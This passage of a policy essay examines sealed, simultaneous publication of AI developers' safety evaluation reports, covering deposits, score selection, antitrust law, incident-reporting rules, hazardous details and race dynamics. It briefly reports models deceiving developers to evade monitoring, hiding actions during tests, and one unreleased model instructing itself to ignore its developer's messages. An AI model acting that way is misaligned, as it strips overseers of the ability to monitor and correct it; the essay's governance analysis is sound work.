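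Keeping a forfeited deposit is harder. American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they can strike out a larger sum as a penalty. The other developers would struggle to show that one missing report had cost them $200 million. They might get a court to accept $5 million, which wouldn't deter a company with billions in revenue. The contract could also let the other parties ask a court to order the developer to hand over its report, but the court might not act before the release date.

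A large deposit could also push an honest developer into sealing a report it no longer believes, for example if it discovers the night before the deadline that its main test was faulty. The rules could let it seal an explanation in its numbered slot instead, to be opened with the other reports. It would get most of its deposit back if an outside evaluator confirmed the fault. A developer that left its slot empty would lose the whole deposit.

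The easiest remedy is to give developers less time to reconsider. They could hand over their deposits and sign the contract before testing starts, when none of them knows how its own model will compare. If a developer then pulls out, readers have good reason to suspect a bad result.

### Opening the report and disowning it

Even if custodians can open a report without the developer's help, the developer can still try to persuade people to ignore it. It might say that the sealed file was a draft, that the test was misconfigured, or that the final model is different. A developer might be tempted to do this if its score looks suspiciously low beside its rivals' scores, or if it was the only one to declare its model above a threshold.

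Sometimes the excuse will be true. A misconfigured test distorted some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores, and a rule against corrections would have left readers with the wrong figures. Developers should be able to add a dated correction beside the original report, but not replace it.

A senior executive could also sign a statement that the company relied on the report in deciding whether to release the model, and the company would seal the statement with the report. A developer that later called its report a draft would be admitting either that the statement was false or that it had based the decision on a draft. An outside evaluator could repeat the disputed test. Over several rounds, readers could also check whether a developer's corrections keep moving its scores towards its rivals' scores. If correcting an honest mistake is equally likely to move a score towards the rivals' scores or away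 from them, the chance that five corrections in a row move towards them is only 1 in 32.

### Guessing from the last round

Sealing works best in the first round. In later rounds, every developer has its rivals' previous reports and can use them to estimate the new results, because successive models from the same company often differ by a predictable amount.

Suppose the developer with three defensible scores improves its model, so that all three rise by 6 points in each round. It expects the rival's score to rise by 6 points too. It therefore adds 6 to the rival's last score and seals whichever of its own three scores is closest to the total.

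| Round | Scores it could defend | Its guess at the rival's score | What it seals | What the rival reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 47%, 58% | No previous report | 47% | 45% |
| 2 | 44%, 53%, 64% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 50%, 59%, 70% | 56% | 59% | 57% |

In rounds 2 and 3, the company would have chosen the same scores even if it had read its rival's reports first. Although the seal kept those reports hidden, it did not affect the company's scores.

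The guess fails when the rival's model improves by much more than usual. If the rival had jumped to 75% in round 3, the developer would still have sealed 59%, and readers would have seen the difference. Sealing therefore keeps some of its value for surprising results, which are often the ones readers most need.

Longer gaps between rounds and new test questions would make previous reports less useful for guessing a rival's next score. But neither stops a developer from choosing which of several settings to report. Organizers could require scores for all the settings, or have each developer register one setting in advance for several rounds. A developer that had to report every score could still guess its rival's, but the guess wouldn't help it decide what to report.

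### What competition law allows

Developers must talk to competitors to agree on the rules of a round, and that can be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing regardless of its effects, but they usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). They are more suspicious of an exchange if a few companies dominate the market, or if the information is recent, identifies each company and goes only to the participants.

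Frontier AI is a concentrated market, and the reports would be recent and name each developer. However, they would cover dangerous capabilities, not prices, and the public and rivals would receive them at the same time. A sealed round may therefore be legally safer than the private, informal calls between safety teams that it might replace.

Planning the disclosure is riskier. To pick a date, the developers might discuss when their next models will be ready. If they agreed that nobody would launch until the reports opened, customers could accuse them of conspiring to delay products. An agreed pass mark could turn into an agreement on how much each company spends on safeguards.

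In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are paid subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026). Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a disclosure round would involve a signed contract, so plaintiffs would only have to show that it restrained trade.

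Good intentions may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. An expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. Developers would do better to argue that the round helps customers compare products than that safety justifies a loss of competition.

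European law could apply to looser contacts, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The EU's highest court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company uses what it has learned from a competitor unless the company proves otherwise. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines warn that sharing certain sensitive facts, including future product features that matter to customers, can be illegal even without proof of harm. A conversation about what next month's model can do might fall into that category.

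An antitrust case over diesel cars shows how safety cooperation could go wrong. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings on cleaning exhaust gases, which was legal. But they also agreed on the size of the cleaning-fluid tanks and reassured one another that none of them would clean much better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. AI developers could probably agree legally on a common format for reporting a biology test, but a promise that nobody would adopt a stricter threshold than the others would look much more like the carmakers' agreement.

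### A custodian or a government in the middle

Alaga and Schuett suggest that working through a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns, but that depends on what the third party passes on. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged salary information with the help of a consultant. A custodian of AI reports would be safer if it consulted each developer separately, wrote the rules itself, and shared no information before publication. It should also leave developers free to launch at any time after sealing.

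Government sponsorship gives companies limited protection from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that encouragement from officials doesn't by itself make an illegal agreement legal. In the EU, companies remain liable if a national law merely encourages them to restrict competition, but they can escape fines for past conduct if the law required it and left them no choice. A legal duty to submit a report by a certain day would therefore protect developers better than an invitation from a minister.

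An American developer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter doesn't prevent customers from suing. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion opposed a special exemption for AI safety cooperation, but several welcomed such letters or other guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

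There is little guidance for now. CEI, a free-market research group, notes that the previous US administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to ProMarket. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

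This uncertainty may already limit joint work. An article in Lawfare argues that perceived antitrust risk alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a similar analysis, which noted that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025 and suggested that antitrust concerns may hinder work on unreleased ones. A disclosure round would need to cover unreleased models.

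Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a partial solution in July 2026. Their bill would give AI developers a defense in court if they had collaborated in good faith and only to address a covered security risk (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Developers would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand and prove that they qualified. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill and compares it with a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The Schiff–Banks bill is mainly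 a response to foreign companies copying American models, so it might not cover routine reports on a developer's own model.

Companies that ask for more antitrust protection face suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter regulation and permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. But the companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and a disclosure round needs much less. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. A round that only publishes safety reports, and leaves prices, launches and safeguards to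 each company, is probably legal in the United States and the EU, though the developers' lawyers might still want a letter confirming this.

### What a known name adds

OpenAI or Google can't cheat, disappear and return under a new name, as an anonymous participant in a blockchain protocol can. Customers and journalists will remember that a company left its slot empty, and its rivals can keep it out of other joint projects, within the limits of competition law. Reputation is a weak deterrent if nobody is watching, so the custodians should keep a public record of who joined, who withdrew and who corrected a report.

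Courts and regulators can also investigate what cryptography can't detect. They can demand emails, question employees and compare a sealed score with the records of the test. The developer's signature on the sealed report would help them, because it makes it hard for the developer to deny having submitted the report. In the United States, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that knowingly publishes a false score while selling shares could face a fraud case.

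A good way to break up side agreements is to waive the fine for the first company to confess, as competition authorities often do. Each member of a secret deal then has to worry that another will report it. In the diesel case, Daimler revealed the agreement and avoided a fine of about €727 million. Under a similar rule, if developers B and C secretly agreed on their scores, either could escape the penalty by reporting the agreement.

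But these punishments are slow. The carmakers' agreement ended in 2014, and the fines came nearly seven years later. AI developers replace their models within months. Authorities also have trouble getting documents and testimony from companies in other countries, especially when the governments are rivals. A court could punish a developer for lying in a sealed report, but probably long after customers had stopped using the model it described.

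## Legal deadlines, hazardous details and the effect on competition

Keeping an evaluation report sealed for a month can cause harm, unlike keeping an auction bid sealed, because the report may describe a danger that governments could act on today. It may also contain details that nobody should ever publish. Opening the reports together also shows each developer how far ahead or behind it is, which might tempt some developers to take less care.

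### Does a test score count as an incident?

Developers must report some safety problems to governments within days, even if they have sealed the results. But most of these rules cover incidents, and a test score rarely counts as an incident.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of its model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

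A score of 58% on a set of hacking tasks is therefore not an incident, however alarming, but the model's behavior during the test could be one. Developers don't design hacking tests to elicit deception, so if a model hid its actions from its developer during such a test, and the risk was serious enough, the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. From January 1, 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after it has good reason to believe that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Both states allow only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

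The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also bases its reporting deadlines on harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example that a company has two days to report a model that has caused, or that people reasonably suspect of causing, serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It adds that a disused wiki full of posts by OpenAI's AI agents fits none of these categories cleanly.

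OpenAI addressed part of that gap in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers worrying behavior even if it causes no harm. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay any case. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. Behavior like this during a test could qualify for disclosure, though a high test score alone wouldn't.

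| Rule | Does a high score count? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | No | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act, incidents | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | New York's financial regulator |
| EU code, incidents | No | 2 to 15 days | EU and national authorities |
| OpenAI's own targets | No, but bad behavior does | 6 or 12 business days, or longer | The public |
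| SB 53 and RAISE Act, launch summaries | Yes, if it is part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | By the model's launch | The public |
| EU code, model report | Yes, as part of the risk assessment | Before the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office |

Legislators could have chosen a different threshold for reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialized as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, and considers near-miss reporting in safety-critical industries. A law could go further and require developers to report an alarming test score.

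Developers also decide for themselves whether something is reportable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate a possible incident and then check whether the law requires a report. A sealed report could later expose a bad decision if it described behavior that the developer should have reported months earlier.

### Lock periods and launch dates

California and New York both require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk results by the time it launches a model. Because these summaries are public, they are a bigger problem for sealed disclosure than private incident reports to a regulator, which don't break a seal.

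If a developer seals its report for 30 days on September 1 and launches the model on September 11, it must publish its summary at launch, 20 days before the round opens. A 90-day lock would be even harder to fit around launches, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart.

The simplest solution is to let any developer publish its own results once the sealing deadline has passed, when it is too late for rivals to match them. Both laws ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would give prosecutors evidence against itself if its summary was much more reassuring than its sealed report.

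If publishing early does no harm once the sealing deadline has passed, most rounds don't need a lock as long as 30 days. If custodians hold the keys and developers have two days to seal their reports, all the reports could open on the third day. Only a time-lock puzzle needs the longer delay, in case someone solves it faster than expected.

### A private warning during the lock

A result can be urgent even if no law treats it as an incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* reports that OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be its first model with Critical cyber capabilities. The company also paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter security standards. If it had instead sealed that finding for 30 days, the public would have learned of it on September 6, three days after the model's release.

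A public warning has a drawback before the sealing deadline, because it tells rivals which threshold judgment to match. A private warning to the government would avoid this. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a system based loosely on how security researchers handle software flaws. It works in three steps:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a government clearinghouse.
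2. The clearinghouse passes important reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can do something about the danger.
3. The defenders prepare before the information becomes public.

In one of their examples, a developer discovers before launch that its model is good at hacking. The government and AI companies then use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

A developer taking part in a sealed round could still warn the clearinghouse as soon as it had a result, then seal its report as usual. The report could include a hash of the warning combined with a random string. Once the report was opened, an official who had received the warning and the string could confirm that the developer had told the government the same thing at the time.

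However, the defenders may include rival AI companies. Until the sealing deadline, the clearinghouse should therefore either warn only government agencies or tell rivals what to protect without naming the model or its score. An existing arrangement poses the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, has an agreement for its members to share information about "capabilities of concern", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

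O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to assign the clearinghouse role and strengthen the duty to report. They acknowledged that companies have reasons not to report, and that no agency was clearly responsible for some risks, such as deceptive models. The reporting duty they wanted to strengthen came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Some companies have made their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. The state laws also require large developers to send confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is too slow for a warning, because a developer that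 discovered a danger the day after filing could wait about 90 days to report it, three times as long as a 30-day lock.

### Deciding what to seal

Forced opening recovers a report without the developer's help and publishes everything in the file. Suppose a report explains how a model weakened a widely used encryption method, and the developer learns two weeks later that banks need a year to replace it. If a time-lock puzzle protects the report, the developer cannot stop the explanation from becoming public.

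The developer therefore has to remove hazardous details before sealing. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers a starting point. It sorts the information from biological evaluations into three tiers according to who should see it:

| Audience | Examples | Place in a disclosure round |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, main findings and limitations | The sealed report |
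| Trusted agencies, researchers and companies | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods and detailed analysis | A confidential annex, with its hash in the report |
| Those who must deal with the danger | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test questions | The developer's own files, with a hash in the report |

The hashes, each made with a random string, would stop the developer from rewriting the confidential material later. Rival companies should not see the annex until the sealing deadline, even though the Forum counts other developers among the trusted readers.

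In the middle tier, the Forum would generally share details of model enhancements, such as extra software tools, only with trusted readers. This is awkward for a disclosure round because, in the running example, better tools and more attempts explain why the same model can score 38%, 47% or 58%. If the public report leaves out these details, readers can't see that the developer had a choice of scores. The Forum says many experts wanted the details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement. It suggests developers might publish the hours they spent on enhancements, or the general approach. A sealed report should give at least that much, along with the number of attempts.

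The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts argue a developer should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less hazardous. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. A developer that reports 38% might explain its test fully, while one that reports 58% gives almost no detail. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the reports harder to compare and gives developers an excuse to hide embarrassing facts.

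SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit that excuse. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the redacted information for five years. A disclosure round could adopt the same rules and have a custodian check the redactions before the deadline.

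Some dangers will become apparent only after sealing, so a developer could encrypt its findings and its methods with separate keys. The custodians would always release the findings, but they could hold back the methods if an outside specialist agreed that publishing them would be dangerous. The developer shouldn't make this decision, since it may simply regret what it wrote. The Forum suggests that people could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

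### When rivals learn who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how knowledge of rivals affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster for everyone.

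In an example with two developers, each has a capability anywhere from 0 to 2 and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If each developer knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its safety level at half that capability. A developer with a capability of 1.6 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.8.

If both capabilities are public, the leader risks losing if its safety level exceeds its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.5. A safety level above 0.1 would lower the leader's score below 1.5, and the rival could then win by dropping all precautions.

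| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

The average chance of disaster over all possible pairs is 33% if each developer knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. If neither knew even its own capability, both would choose full safety. Public information makes a close race much more dangerous, but it also lets a leader with a big advantage take more care.

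A disclosure round might often reveal a close race. According to the Center for AI Safety, UK AISI found that the best models free to download trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. In the model of the race, a developer that saw its lead shrink like this would cut its precautions.

The result depends heavily on how hostile the developers are. If each thought that a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the average chance of disaster with public information would fall from 42% to 23%. The model also has a single winner and doesn't let the teams make deals, though real developers sometimes can. Anthropic's conditional willingness to slow down, for instance, depends on knowing what its rivals are doing.

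In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom worried that openness could make a race worse, but favored openness that lets outsiders help with a project's safety work and oversee its plans. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race over many rounds and finds that the case for regulation depends on how soon somebody can win and how risky it is to skip precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the effects of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). It matters in such races how decisive a small advantage is. If luck also helps determine the winner, a developer with a narrow lead gains less by cutting safety.

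A disclosure round must cover unreleased models to prevent matching, but covering them would reveal much more about who is ahead. The organizers can't avoid this entirely. They could publish only whether each model crossed a threshold, which would hide narrow gaps between developers. But this would also hide the choice between 38% and 47% in the example, since both are below the threshold.

### Results that only the government sees

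Developers could also keep rivals from learning who is ahead by giving the results only to the government. The White House developed a voluntary framework for this after an executive order on June 2, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, focused on cybersecurity. Officials briefed major AI companies on August 4 but decided not to publish the framework. Only the participating companies would know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

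Secrecy can keep attackers from learning which attacks a model is good at, and a company may be more candid with officials if its customers and rivals won't read what it says. An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the framework but accepts that the government should withhold information that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack.

The article objects to hiding everything else, including which models the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use and what they find. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or was blocked because of its safety or its developer's political connections. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy too. A company that can't read the criteria will find it harder to prepare for a review than a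 competitor that can. Senate Democrats called for a public framework, and the conservative Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the secret one.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for hazardous results than for the evaluation rules. Hiding a pass mark from developers could stop them from aiming just below it, but the White House showed its framework to the companies it would evaluate and hid it from the public. The companies can therefore aim for the pass mark, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

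A disclosure round could run alongside a 30-day government review. Developers would seal their reports when they submitted their models, and the reports would be opened when the reviews ended, in time for the summaries that state law requires at launch. But the developers would all have to submit their models at about the same time, which brings back the antitrust risk of coordinated launches.

The government could avoid that problem by sealing its own findings. At the end of each review, it would publish a hash of its assessment, regardless of the developer's schedule. Every three months, it would release all the assessments from that period, without the hazardous details. It would hash the public version and the confidential annex separately so that readers could check the released text. Readers could then compare each developer's report with the government's assessment.
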